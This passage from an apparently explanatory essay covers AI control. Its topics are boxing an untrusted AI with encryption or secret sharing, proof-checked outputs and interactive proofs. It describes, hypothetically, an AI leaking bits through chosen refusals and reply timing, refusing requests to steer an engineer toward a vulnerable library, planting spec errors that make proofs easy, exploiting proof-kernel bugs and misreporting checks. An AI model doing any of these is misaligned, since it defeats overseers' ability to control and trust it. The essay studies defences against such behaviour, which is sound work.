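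It also leaves the system free to refuse. A system that proves neither "yes" nor "no" may have found the question too hard, or may be deliberately withholding an answer. A system able to answer all of ten questions can choose which to refuse, and the pattern of refusals can carry up to 10 bits.

Refusals can also steer people's plans. Suppose the engineer asks for a payments program built on one software library, then a second, then a third. The system refuses the first two requests and answers the third because that library has a security hole. Its answer is correct, but the engineer ends up using the library with the hole.

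*Pivotal acts using an unaligned AGI?* describes this loophole as potentially fatal and offers two partial remedies. Users can stop using a system they suspect of holding back, or try other systems on the same questions. This requires some idea of how hard the questions are. They can also decide in advance what they will ask after each possible response, and look for dangerous paths before the system has said anything. But ten questions with two possible outcomes each produce 1,024 paths, and people who could plan all of them might not need much help from the system.

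Timing is easier to deal with. A system that can choose which of 60 seconds to reply in can convey almost 6 bits through that choice. The post's remedy, much like Christiano's ten-minute rule, is for users to release no answer before a deadline and to treat a late answer as a refusal.

### What the box would cost

All of these methods assume that the system can reach people only through the filter, and the cryptographic box is meant to ensure this. Running a program under fully homomorphic encryption takes an estimated 1,000 to 1,000,000 times as long as running it normally, so an hour's work would take between six weeks and 114 years on the same hardware. The 80-question search, which takes 13 hours without the box, would take between a year and a half and 1,500 years inside it. Even with specialised chips, an optimistic forecast is that programs in the box would run 10 to 100 times slower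 than normal.

The forum post *A Solution to Cryptographic Boxes for Unfriendly AI* (2026) proposes a faster method that does not depend on any mathematical problem being hard. It uses secure multi-party computation to split the program among three computers so that none of them holds any information about it. The post's author had earlier backed an encryption scheme for quantum computers that was supposed to offer perfect secrecy, but found that it leaked information about the program.

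The split relies on the fact that two points determine a straight line but one point does not. Suppose the secret is 4 and numbers wrap around to 0 after 10. The owner picks a random slope, say 3, which gives the line y = 4 + 3x. The first computer gets 7, the value at x = 1. The second gets 10, the value at x = 2. The third gets the value at x = 3, which is 13 and wraps around to 2. Each computer has only one point, and every secret from 0 to 10 fits that point equally well with some slope, so even unlimited computing power would not reveal the secret. Any two computers can combine their values to work out the slope and recover the secret.

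The computers can add secrets without communicating. If a second secret, 5, uses the line y = 5 + 2x, the computers hold 7, 9 and 0. Each adds its two values, which gives 3, 8 and 2. These lie on the line y = 9 + 5x, and 9 is the sum of the secrets. Multiplying two lines gives a curve, so the computers have to exchange messages after each multiplication to get back to a line.

The safety argument is similar to the one for homomorphic encryption. Each computer handles numbers that look completely random to it. If the dangerous program could make one of them overheat, the overheating would reveal something about the program, and the mathematics rules that out.

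The demonstration ran the Game of Life, a simple simulation in which cells on a grid live or die according to their neighbours. It ran about three times slower than normal. But all three "computers" were lists in the memory of a single machine, and the program was far smaller than a modern AI.

Real computers would need to be far apart, because signals can leak between neighbouring machines. The post mentions a confirmed leak over 87.5 metres and recommends a distance of at least a kilometre, though even that may not be enough. Light takes about 3.3 microseconds to travel a kilometre, so a program that takes a nanosecond per step and has to wait for a message at every step would run more than 3,000 times slower because of the distance alone. Programs that do many multiplications at once slow down much less, because one exchange can serve all of them.

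The proposal also assumes that the three computers follow the rules and that no two of them pool their values. It replaces a mathematical assumption with a practical one about machines and the people who run them. With more computers, the designers can choose a version in which more of the machines must collude.

### Could AI break the encryption?

The mathematical assumption behind homomorphic encryption has become more open to doubt in 2026, because AI has become good at finding weaknesses in cryptography. These weaknesses involve several mathematical problems, only some of which are relevant to the box.

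In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported that an AI model, Claude Mythos Preview, had significantly weakened HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and improved the attacks on a reduced version of the widely used cipher AES. Neither result affected systems in use. Recovering a HAWK key requires finding a hidden transformation between two lattices (The Hacker News, 2026), whereas the security of homomorphic encryption usually depends on a different problem.

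Several other results concern elliptic-curve cryptography, which protects much of today's internet traffic. OpenAI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture about how long certain logic problems take to solve. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) cites an October 2026 paper by Akshima, Kiltz and others that builds on this refutation to give a subexponential algorithm for the problem behind elliptic-curve cryptography. This means that the work needed to break a key grows more slowly with the key's length than any exponential function. The algorithm runs on ordinary computers, according to kjfriedo's *Objavili sa subexponenciálne útoky na diskrétny logaritmus na eliptických krivkách*.

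On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI jointly announced that each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They named no algorithms but said the newer US standards designed to resist quantum computers were not affected. A few days earlier, the US National Security Agency had issued a warning about systems that Wang (2026), in *Did AI rediscover a cryptographic attack NSA had known since 2015?*, identifies as those based on elliptic curves. Homomorphic encryption does not use elliptic curves, so these findings do not break the box.

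A result that Anthropic published on November 30, 2026 comes much closer. It concerns learning with errors, or LWE, the problem behind most homomorphic encryption. LWE asks for the solution to a set of equations whose right-hand sides are slightly wrong. For example, if numbers wrap around after 16, someone might publish

3x + 4y ≈ 10  
7x + 2y ≈ 6

The secret is x = 2, y = 5, which gives 9 and 7 before the errors are added. School algebra would find the secret if there were no errors, but no efficient method is known when there are hundreds of unknowns and small random errors.

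The fastest homomorphic schemes use a variant of LWE called Ring-LWE, in which the coefficients follow a regular pattern. The pattern makes keys smaller and computation faster, but Anthropic's AI found a quantum algorithm that exploits it. *Now It Can Be Told* (Aaronson, 2026) concludes that Ring-LWE and the related Module-LWE can no longer be considered hard for quantum computers, while ordinary LWE, which lacks the pattern, apparently remains unbroken.

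The algorithm's running time grows roughly like n^(log n), where *n* measures the size of the pattern. Ignoring constants, that is 2¹⁰⁰ steps when *n* is 1,024 and 2¹²¹ when *n* is 2,048. An attack that took 2ⁿ steps would go from 2¹⁰²⁴ to 2²⁰⁴⁸. Making *n* larger therefore adds much less security than cryptographers had expected.

The constants are enormous, though. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), written by cryptographers whom Anthropic had briefed, estimates that breaking even the smallest versions of the current US standards would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, likewise says the result does not break lattice-based cryptography.

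Later improvements to the attack may threaten homomorphic encryption more than they threaten those standards. The standards keep *n* at 256 and get extra security by combining more blocks, and the attack slows down sharply as the number of blocks grows. Homomorphic schemes based on Ring-LWE typically use a single block and raise *n* into the thousands, and the new algorithm scales well with *n*. CIRG also mentions separate attacks on patterned lattices, which build on the same OpenAI refutation. These attacks need no quantum computer, but they are only slightly faster than exponential.

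Designers could use ordinary LWE instead. According to CIRG, Anthropic found no better attack on mainstream systems based on it, and some of Anthropic's other results strengthen the theory behind them. But homomorphic encryption is even slower without the pattern, and the amount of computation the box needs is already its main practical obstacle.

The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted in Willison (2026), thinks the timing is good because the world is already choosing new encryption standards and AI can expose the weak candidates early, unless AI undermines all the hard problems that such encryption depends on. In that case, homomorphic encryption would fail too, but splitting a program among three computers would still work. Guan and colleagues similarly question whether it is prudent to rely on unproven cryptographic assumptions when supervising AI.

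A box's encryption also has to meet a higher standard than a bank's. Cryptographers trust a scheme because many capable people have tried and failed to break it, but their failure is weak evidence that a more capable system would fail too. The danger also continues after the AI stops running, because anyone who keeps a copy of the encrypted program could decrypt it years later, once a better attack is available, and run it without the box. The designers would have to delete every encrypted copy as carefully as they guard the key.

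## Accepting only answers with machine-checkable proofs

The filter in Christiano's scheme lets an answer through only if a program can confirm that it is valid. Proof assistants, which are programs that check proofs written in a formal language, greatly widen the range of answers that can pass. They can handle most of mathematics and many claims about software. Leonardo de Moura introduced the proof assistant Lean in 2013, and Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, describes it as the most popular among mathematicians.

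To use Lean, someone writes a statement and a proof, and a small program called the kernel checks that the proof establishes the statement. Take the statement 2 ≤ 4. Lean defines "≤" for whole numbers by two rules:

- refl: for every number n, n ≤ n.
- step: if n ≤ m, then n ≤ m + 1.

The expression step(step(refl(2))) is a proof of 2 ≤ 4. The kernel checks it from the inside out. refl(2) gives 2 ≤ 2, the first step gives 2 ≤ 3, and the second gives 2 ≤ 4, which matches the statement. If a prover offered the same expression as a proof of 2 ≤ 5, the kernel would reject it because the result doesn't match. No expression proves 4 ≤ 2, because refl starts with two equal numbers and each step increases only the one on the right.

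The proof is a certificate, so it makes no difference who found it or why. *Prediction* (2025) argues that this makes language models well suited to writing proofs, because the checker rejects anything a model makes up and the model has to try again. The checker also rejects invalid proofs from a hostile system. If the kernel has no bugs and the underlying logic is consistent, the checker will never accept a false statement. Completeness is weaker, because an honest system has to find a formal proof, which some true statements do not have, and nobody can generally tell in advance how long a proof will be.

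Until recently, writing formal proofs took too much work for most purposes. Hales reports that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack spheres, took about 20 work-years and 500,000 lines. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* announced that Claude had written a 13-million-line Lean proof of the theorem in 11 days, working largely on its own.

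### Proof-carrying code

George Necula applied this idea to untrusted software in *Proof-Carrying Code* (1997). Suppose an operating system is to run a stranger's program at full speed, with access to its own memory. Under Necula's method, the stranger supplies a proof that the program is safe:

1. The recipient publishes a safety policy, such as "a program may read only the memory it has been given."
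2. The supplier sends a program and a proof.
3. The recipient's own software goes through the program and works out a formula that must be true if the program is to obey the policy. If the program reads item *i* from a list of 100 payments, numbered from 0, the formula includes 0 ≤ *i* ≤ 99.
4. A small checker confirms that the proof establishes this formula.
5. The recipient runs the program without monitoring it for breaches of the policy.

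The recipient derives the formula to be proved from the program it received, so a supplier cannot substitute a valid proof of an easier claim. If someone alters the program in transit, either the proof no longer matches the formula and the checker rejects it, or the altered program still satisfies the policy.

The method guarantees only that the program follows the policy. A program that never reads forbidden memory can still calculate payments wrongly. To rule that out, the recipient has to specify what the program should do.

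### A sorting program that returns nothing

Suppose the engineer at the payments company asks an untrusted system for a sorting program and a proof that, for every input list, the output is in ascending order. The system sends a program that always returns an empty list. The proof is short and valid, because an empty list contains no two items in the wrong order.

The engineer could add a requirement that the output have the same length as the input, or that it contain the same distinct numbers. Even together, these are not enough. For the input [5, 2, 5]:

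| Output | In order | Same length | Same distinct numbers | Each number as often as before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| [ ] | Yes | No | No | No |
| [5, 5, 5] | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| [2, 5] | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| [2, 2, 5] | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| [2, 5, 5] | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The right specification has two parts: the output is in order, and every item appears in it exactly as often as in the input.

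Even then, the engineer must trust that the kernel and the computer it runs on won't accept an invalid proof, that the formal specification expresses what the engineer meant (the first version did not), and that the program does no harm in ways the specification doesn't cover. The corrected specification still lets a program hide a key in the order of tied records or send a copy of the list elsewhere. Requiring tied records to keep their original order would prevent the program from hiding a key there, because each input would have exactly one correct output, but it wouldn't prevent the program from sending out a copy of the list.

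### Bugs in the checker

In 2026 AI systems became good at finding bugs in proof assistants. In July, Lean (2026) fixed a kernel bug that Patrick Hulin had found with the help of the AI model GPT-5.6 Sol. The bug let a malicious program make the kernel accept a proof of any theorem, provided the program ran in the same process as the kernel. A Lean file can contain programs that run while Lean is processing it, so it is safer to export the proof as plain data and check that data separately.

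A few days later, a second bug produced a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture is that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add 1 when it is odd. Starting from 6, this gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1. On July 25, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted proof that the conjecture is false, and both Lean's kernel and an independent checker called nanoda accepted it.

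de Moura (2026), in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, explains how. The kernel failed to check one part of certain definitions, and an invalid expression placed there could be used to prove a contradiction, from which any statement follows. Nanoda did check that part, but the copy in use was a week old and had an unrelated bug that its developers had since fixed. The expression in the unchecked spot was one that the old nanoda accepted. Lean's developers had a fix ready an hour after they received a report of the bug.

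Two checkers protect well against accidental errors, since a random mistake is unlikely to hit a bug in both, but a hostile prover can look for one that does. Lawrence Paulson, who created the proof assistant Isabelle, wrote in Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026) that he knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that a kernel had missed. Two days later, de Moura reported that an OpenAI system had found several more mistakes in Lean's kernel and that nanoda caught all of them. Independent checkers therefore help, but users need current versions.

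A stronger remedy is to prove that the checker is correct. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes con-leche, a checker that Claude wrote and proved consistent under close human supervision. The proof rules out programming mistakes in the checker, assuming that a standard form of set theory is consistent. Lean's official kernel checked this proof, so relying on it still requires some trust in that kernel. The compiler that turns con-leche into machine code could also have bugs. A second version, con-ron, uses a different programming language and compiler, which are unlikely to have the same bugs.

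Bugs outside the kernel can also mislead users. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (Ilunga, 2026) includes a screenshot in which Lean marks a nonsensical proof of the theorem as checked. The bug was in a function that cuts pieces out of text, and the kernel's logic was sound.

Breitner, who supervised the work on con-leche, had not yet seen an AI exploit a bug in Lean without being asked to (*Riemann con leche*, 2026). That is reassuring about current models, but a proof checker has to be sound even against a system that would exploit a bug unprompted.

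### Checking the right statement

A kernel cannot check whether a formal statement means what its reader thinks. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, gives an example in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a version of Fermat's Last Theorem in which aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers when *n* is at least 3. In Lean the natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false.

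People would notice this mistake, because nobody could prove the statement. A mistake that makes a statement too easy to prove is more dangerous, because the proof still succeeds. The engineer's first specification had a mistake of this kind.

Long definitions make such mistakes harder to find. The company Axiom announced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of a large part of algebra. The theorem's statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-written library, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the most intricate of them. He considers the proof's existence by far the best evidence that the statement is right. That is reasonable if any mistakes are accidental, since a random mistake would probably make the theorem false. But the proof's existence gives little protection against a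 hostile system that wrote both the definitions and the proof, because the system could deliberately introduce a mistake that makes the theorem easier to prove.

Sometimes a formal proof covers less than its readers assume. OpenAI released several hundred mathematics papers in October 2026. Buzzard found that for about 38 (13%) of the 290 results with Lean code, the code does not state the main theorem. OpenAI had not claimed that the code did. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the headline theorem in its code is only a corollary from the same paper.

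A written proof can also differ from the formal proof published with it. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, describes an example from a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen. They found that the Lean proof of OpenAI's result on the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, does not correspond to the written proof. A successful check therefore supports the formal statement, but the written explanation may still be wrong.

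### How the Riemann proof was checked

The largest test of these methods so far began on November 20, 2026, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis made with Claude. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, with no accompanying paper. According to Torres, Alpöge explained that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. Someone reading 100 pages a day would need almost seven years to finish.

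The hypothesis concerns the zeta function, which encodes how the prime numbers are distributed. Apart from −2, −4, −6 and so on, every number at which the function equals zero should have real part ½. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof within a day, using four questions that Buzzard had published the week before:

1. Is the formal statement right? It was already in Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, where experts had examined it. Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, had described it 16 months earlier, so the AI that wrote the proof had no part in choosing it.
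2. Does the code compile? Dozens of people compiled it and obtained the same exported proof.
3. Does it prove that statement? A huge library could redefine the zeta function and prove something trivial under the same name. The reviewers put Mathlib's statement in a separate file, and two independent programs confirmed that it matched the theorem proved.
4. Is the proof valid? Lean's kernel, con-leche, con-ron and several checkers by other developers accepted the exported data, which could not run any hidden code.

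Sutherland (2026) reports in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that the proof has 175,187 modules and uses only Lean's three standard axioms. Checking the axioms matters because a dishonest prover could add the desired conclusion as one. Nanoda checked the whole proof in just under 28 minutes.

Sutherland ran these checks with Claude Code, an Anthropic product, and an untrusted assistant could misreport results. The other groups' checks address that worry and also compensate for the bug that Ilunga described, which affects Lean 4.33.1, the version Sutherland used to compile the proof. Nanoda is written in the programming language Rust, so it does not depend on the faulty function.

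This is close to an ideal case for an untrusted prover. People wrote and published a short statement before the proof existed, and many of them checked the result on separate machines. An engineer who needs a new program usually has to write a new specification, and few people will examine it.

### What verified programs guarantee

Experiments with verified software show how much it matters what a proof covers. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes tests of lean-zip, a file-compression program that AI agents wrote and proved correct in Lean. One main theorem is that compressing any data smaller than a gigabyte and then decompressing it gives back the original. This theorem alone doesn't rule out a program that compresses nothing.

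An AI agent ran the program on altered or random inputs more than 105 million times and found no memory errors in the program's code. It also found two bugs in parts the proofs didn't cover. One let a 156-byte file whose header listed several exabytes of data crash the program, because nobody had verified the code that reads file headers.

The other bug was in Lean's runtime, the software that every compiled Lean program relies on. To store *n* bytes, the runtime reserved 24 + *n* bytes. When *n* was 2⁶⁴ − 1, the largest number the runtime could represent, the sum wrapped around to 23. The runtime then reserved only 23 bytes for far more data, which could overwrite other memory.

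In October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* presented proofs for 123 widely used open-source libraries, produced with the company Theorem. Google already tested these libraries by fuzzing, which means running a program on many automatically generated inputs and watching for crashes. Claude turned these tests into theorems and proved that no input below a certain size could cause a crash.

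EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes proofs that each of 239 test programs exits normally, without a memory error or a failed internal check, on every input under 64 megabytes. There are more than 2^500,000,000 such inputs.

The proofs totaled about 180 million lines. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports that a typical proof has about 600,000 lines for a program of 18,000 machine instructions, or about 33 lines per instruction. Claude also found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed.

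These proofs are about the compiled machine code, so users do not have to trust the compiler. But they assume a mathematical model of Linux and of a processor design called RISC-V. They do not cover the same library compiled for another type of processor, or functions that the test programs never call. The proofs also establish little about whether the results are right. For example, an image library could return a blank picture for every file without ever crashing. In one case Claude went further and proved that the Linux kernel's version of zlib, a compression library, follows the published standard for its format.

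These projects do not show how often a model succeeds at writing a new program to a given specification. *A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc and colleagues, 2025) measured this on 12,504 specifications. Models produced a program and an accepted proof for 82% of the tasks in Dafny, 44% in Rust with the verification tool Verus, and 27% in Lean. The tasks differed between languages, so the figures are not directly comparable. They also date from September 2025, before the large projects of 2026, and current models probably do better.

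Part of the gap comes from how the languages work. *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (Dafny, 2025) explains that Dafny uses automated solvers to find much of the proof, and the programmer adds hints where they fail. Verus also relies on such a solver. In Lean, the model has to supply a proof that the kernel can check in full. Getting the higher success rates therefore means trusting more software, because a solver is much larger than Lean's kernel and a bug in the solver could let a faulty program through.

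As proofs become easier to produce, deciding what to prove becomes a larger share of the work. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue in *The proof is in the spec* that specifications and models are now the bottleneck. Their company sells verification services, so they have a stake in this claim, but the experience with the 123 libraries is consistent with it. Claude could take the requirement "does not crash" from existing tests, but nobody had written down what most of the libraries should compute.

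### Using powerful AI only through proofs

The physicist Max Tegmark and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro want to make proof the basis for controlling AI in general. In *Provably safe systems* (2023), they argue that proof is the only approach that can guarantee control of an AI more capable than people. They reason that such a system might outwit any human reviewer but could not prove a false statement, however intelligent it was.

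Under their proposal, an AI would write an ordinary program that does the same job as a neural network, or other tools would extract the network's method and turn it into a program. The program would come with a proof that it meets human requirements, so people would not have to trust a network they do not understand. Secure hardware would check such proofs and would not act without them. Dangerous machines could then operate only under rules that someone had stated formally.

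Andrew Dickson objects in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that proofs are about symbols, while the dangers people care about are physical. For example, proving that a machine that makes DNA to order will never produce anything harmful would require an accurate model of the human body and of how diseases spread, which nobody has. Even with a perfect model, people would need precise measurements of the world to apply it, and they would have to keep inspecting the machine to make sure it still matched its description.

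Tegmark and Omohundro's design avoids part of this problem by proving something narrower. The rule "make only sequences that an authorised person has approved" is about data and digital signatures, so people can state it exactly. Biologists would still have to judge which sequences are safe, and the proof wouldn't show whether they were right.

For physical claims, *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple and colleagues, including Tegmark and Omohundro, 2024) makes the guarantee relative to a stated model of the world. The model can be cautious instead of exact. For example, if a robot arm might overshoot by up to five centimetres, a proof that it never hits anyone can allow for every overshoot in that range without predicting the arm's exact movement.

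This answers the demand for a perfect model, but the five-centimetre limit still comes from measurement, and a hostile system would have reason to look for ways around it. Computer memory offers a precedent. Proofs about software normally assume that a stored bit changes only when a program writes to it. In 2014 researchers showed that repeatedly reading the same rows of some memory chips could flip bits in neighbouring rows, an effect called Rowhammer. A program could therefore satisfy every condition in its proof and still change data it had no permission to modify.

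## Questioning one untrusted system: interactive proofs

A proof checker has to read a formal proof from beginning to end, which can mean millions of lines. Some true claims may have no short proof. Suppose a payments program has 100 on/off settings, and an engineer wants to verify that no combination makes it charge a customer twice. There are 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, combinations, and nobody knows a general way to write a short proof that all of them are safe.

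In an interactive proof, the verifier can establish such a claim by asking the prover random questions. A prover defending a false claim has to commit to each answer before it knows the next question, and it will almost certainly give an answer the verifier can refute.

The method works because two different straight lines cross at most once. If someone claims that two lines are the same, comparing them at one random point will probably reveal any difference.

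To use this fact, theorists turn logical claims into arithmetic. A setting has the value 1 if it is on and 0 if it is off. "x₁ and x₂ are both on" becomes x₁x₂, which equals 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false. "x₁ is off" becomes 1 − x₁. These two rules are enough to build a polynomial that equals 1 for every dangerous combination of settings and 0 for every safe one. The sum of its values over all combinations is the number of dangerous ones, so the program is safe if the sum is 0.

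### The sum-check protocol

The sum-check protocol lets a verifier confirm such a sum without adding it up. Kalai (2024), in *The Power of Interactive Proof Systems*, sets out the general version. A small example is the polynomial

g(x₁, x₂) = 2x₁ + x₁x₂,

with all arithmetic modulo 101, which means keeping only the remainder after dividing by 101. For the inputs (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0) and (1, 1), its values are 0, 0, 2 and 3, so the sum is 5. An honest prover claims 5, and the exchange goes as follows:

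1. The prover leaves the first input open and adds up over the second: g(x, 0) + g(x, 1) = 2x + 3x = 5x. It sends 5x.
2. The verifier checks this against the claimed sum. At 0 and 1 the line 5x has the values 0 and 5, which add up to 5.
3. The verifier picks a random number for the first input, say 7. The line has the value 35 there, so the prover is now claiming that g(7, 0) + g(7, 1) = 35.
4. The prover leaves the second input open and sends g(7, x) = 14 + 7x.
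5. The verifier checks that the values at 0 and 1, which are 14 and 21, add up to 35.
6. The verifier picks a random number for the second input, say 10. The prover's line gives 14 + 70 = 84. The verifier also works out g(7, 10) = 2 × 7 + 7 × 10 = 84. The two agree, so it accepts.

Now suppose the prover claims that the sum is 6. It cannot send 5x, because its values at 0 and 1 add up to 5. It has to send a different line, such as 6x, which agrees with 5x only at 0. The verifier picks 0 with probability 1/101. If the verifier picks 7, the prover has to defend another false claim, that g(7, 0) + g(7, 1) = 42.

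The true line, 14 + 7x, would fail the next check, so the prover again has to send a different one, such as 14 + 14x, which agrees with the true line only at x = 0. If the verifier picks 10, the prover's line gives 154, or 53 modulo 101, while g(7, 10) is 84, so the verifier rejects. The prover avoids detection only if one of the two random numbers is a point where a false line crosses the true one, so its chance is at most 2/101, or about 2%.

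The verifier must not reveal its random numbers early. If the prover knew that 7 was coming, it could claim 6 and send 86 + 36x. At 0 and 1, this line gives 86 and 21 (122 modulo 101), which add up to 6 modulo 101. At 7, it gives 35, the same as the true line. The prover could then answer every later question honestly.

In general, as Kalai shows, the verifier accepts a false claim with probability at most dm/p, where m is the number of inputs, d is the highest power of any input, and p is the prime modulus. For the program with 100 settings, p should be larger than 2¹⁰⁰ so that a large count of dangerous combinations cannot wrap around to 0. If d is 3, the chance of error is below 300/2¹⁰⁰, or less than one in 10²⁷. The verifier needs 100 short rounds and one evaluation of the polynomial, instead of 2¹⁰⁰ evaluations.

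### How much a verifier can check

IP is the class of yes-or-no questions that have an interactive proof with a polynomial-time verifier. PSPACE is the class of questions that a computer can settle with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. In 1990 Adi Shamir used the sum-check protocol to prove that the two classes are equal (IP = PSPACE).

PSPACE contains all of NP, because a computer can try every certificate and reuse the same memory each time. It also contains questions that seem to have no short certificate, such as whether the first player can force a win from a given position in the board game Hex, on a board of any size. A polynomial-time verifier can check the answer to any question in PSPACE. Soundness holds even against a prover with unlimited computing power, and it relies on no unproven assumptions.

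However, no real AI could do the work that Shamir's protocol requires of the honest prover. For a computation that uses S bits of memory, Kalai puts the prover's running time at 2^(S log S) or more. With 100 bits of memory, that is about 2⁶⁶⁴ steps, even if the computation itself takes only a million.

Doubly-efficient proofs also limit the honest prover's running time to at most polynomial in the time the computation takes, and ideally proportional to it. The verifier's running time should be close to the time it takes to read the input. Soundness still holds against provers with unlimited computing power. In 2008 Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum published a doubly-efficient proof for computations that split into a small number of layers, where all the steps in a layer can run at once.

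For example, multiplying two 1,000 × 1,000 tables of numbers by the school method takes a billion multiplications, which can all run at once. Ten further layers of additions combine the results. The verifier starts with a claim about the output and uses the sum-check protocol to reduce it to a claim about the layer below. It repeats this down to the input, which it can read itself. Its work grows with the two million input numbers and the eleven layers, but hardly at all with the billion multiplications. If every step of a computation depends on the one before, there are as many layers as steps, and the verifier saves no work.

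### When the computation consults a person

These results require someone to write the computation out in full. At the end of the sum-check protocol, the verifier calculated g(7, 10), although the original question was only about inputs of 0 and 1. It could do this because it had the formula.

Many tasks have no such formula because they depend on human judgment or a large database. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) gives the example of training a language model to write long legal contracts, where a person has to judge whether each passage is right. Suppose two bits select one of four clauses for a lawyer to judge. The lawyer can judge the clause selected by (0, 1) or (1, 1), but (7, 10) doesn't select a clause.

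Theorists treat the lawyer as a black-box function that both prover and verifier can query. A protocol relativizes if its guarantees hold whatever black-box function the computation consults. The alignment team at the UK's AI Security Institute, cited by Chen and colleagues, holds that an interactive proof has to relativize to be relevant to AI safety. Shamir's result does not relativize, since IP and PSPACE differ if both can consult a random black-box function, as theorists showed in the 1990s.

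Barbara, Chiesa and Guan (2024) proved in *Relativized Succinct Arguments in the ROM Do Not Exist* that there are computations making *t* queries to a random black-box function that no verifier can check with substantially fewer than *t* queries. This holds even if the verifier and prover exchange many messages, and even if the soundness guarantee is weakened to cover only provers with limited computing power.

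To see why, suppose the prover claims that a table of a million random bits contains an even number of 1s, when the true number is odd. The prover flips one randomly chosen bit in its own copy, which makes the claim true of that copy, and then follows the honest prover's instructions using the altered copy. The verifier would accept if the altered copy were the real table, so it can catch the prover only by looking up the flipped bit. The altered copy is also a table of random bits, so the prover's messages don't reveal which bit was flipped. A verifier that looks up 1,000 bits therefore finds it with probability 1/1,000.

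One way to avoid the impossibility result is to add a second AI that argues honestly against the first, as in debate. Other methods use only one AI but make assumptions about the computation or the black-box function.

### Robust computations

The parity of a million bits is an extreme case, because changing any one bit changes the output. Chen and colleagues consider ε-robust computations, whose output never changes when up to a fraction ε of the black-box answers change.

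For example, a payments company has received 10,000 complaints and wants to know whether at least half are justified. A trained reviewer would uphold 7,000 of them. The answer is still "yes" if 2,000 of the reviewer's judgments change, so for these complaints the computation is 0.2-robust. A prover that claims the opposite has to falsify more than a fifth of the judgments, and spot checks would soon find one that is false. The protocol has four steps:

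1. The prover runs the whole computation, records every question and answer, and sends a short fingerprint of the list. To make the fingerprint, it applies a hash function, which scrambles data into a short code, to each entry, then to pairs of codes, and so on until one code remains. The prover can later reveal any entry with a few codes that tie it to the fingerprint, but changing an entry would require two pieces of data with the same code, which are infeasible to find if the hash function is secure.
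2. The prover shows that the recorded answers lead to the claimed output. Since the answers are now written down, this is an ordinary computation, and a short proof published by Joe Kilian in 1992 can establish it.
3. The verifier picks 2/ε random positions in the list, and the prover reveals those entries.
4. The verifier puts the same questions to the black-box function and accepts only if every answer matches.

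If the claimed output is false, more than a fraction ε of the recorded answers must be wrong. The chance that 2/ε random checks miss every wrong answer is at most (1 − ε)^(2/ε), which is below e⁻², or about 14%. In the example, ten checks miss with probability 0.8¹⁰, or 11%, and sixty checks miss about once in 650,000 attempts. The number of checks needed depends on ε, not on the number of complaints, so sixty would also be enough for ten million complaints with the same margin.

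This protocol depends on the hash function. Chen and colleagues also give a version that is sound against provers with unlimited computing power. It takes roughly d/ε queries, where d is the number of stages at which new questions depend on earlier answers. In this version, the verifier's running time also grows with the size of the computation.

Whether a task is robust depends on the question. In the contract example, every passage has to be right, so one bad clause changes the answer and the computation is not robust. Chen and colleagues suggest adding redundancy to make tasks robust, such as by asking several people and taking the majority view. This works well against scattered mistakes but less well against a prover that concentrates its lies. If five lawyers judge each of 10,000 clauses, three false answers out of 50,000 can hide one bad clause. The computation then tolerates only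 two changed answers, so ε is 2/50,000 and the formula 2/ε gives 50,000 checks, as many as there are answers. An engineer looking for a single hidden fault in a program has the same problem.

The honest prover also has to know the answer to every question. Asking the reviewer about all 10,000 complaints would defeat the purpose, so an AI would have to predict the reviewer's judgments. If it is right 95% of the time, then in about 40% of cases at least one of ten checks will fail and the verifier will reject a true claim. A verifier could tolerate a few mismatches but would then need more checks to keep the same soundness.

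Chen and colleagues give another protocol that needs only one query and does not require the computation to be robust. It assumes that the black-box function is a polynomial of low degree, so two different sets of answers agree at very few points, like the lines in the sum-check protocol. Any database can be extended to such a polynomial, but the verifier then needs a trusted source for the polynomial's value at a random point. A human reviewer could not supply that value, and calculating it normally requires reading the whole database.

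### Rewinding the prover

The protocol for robust computations uses a fingerprint to stop the prover from changing its recorded answers in response to the verifier's questions. Guan and colleagues achieve this without cryptography, whose unproven assumptions are under increasing scrutiny because of AI. Their method, which they call a rewindable interactive proof, applies when the verifier controls the machine running the AI. The verifier can then save the AI's state, ask a question, restore the saved state, and ask a different question.

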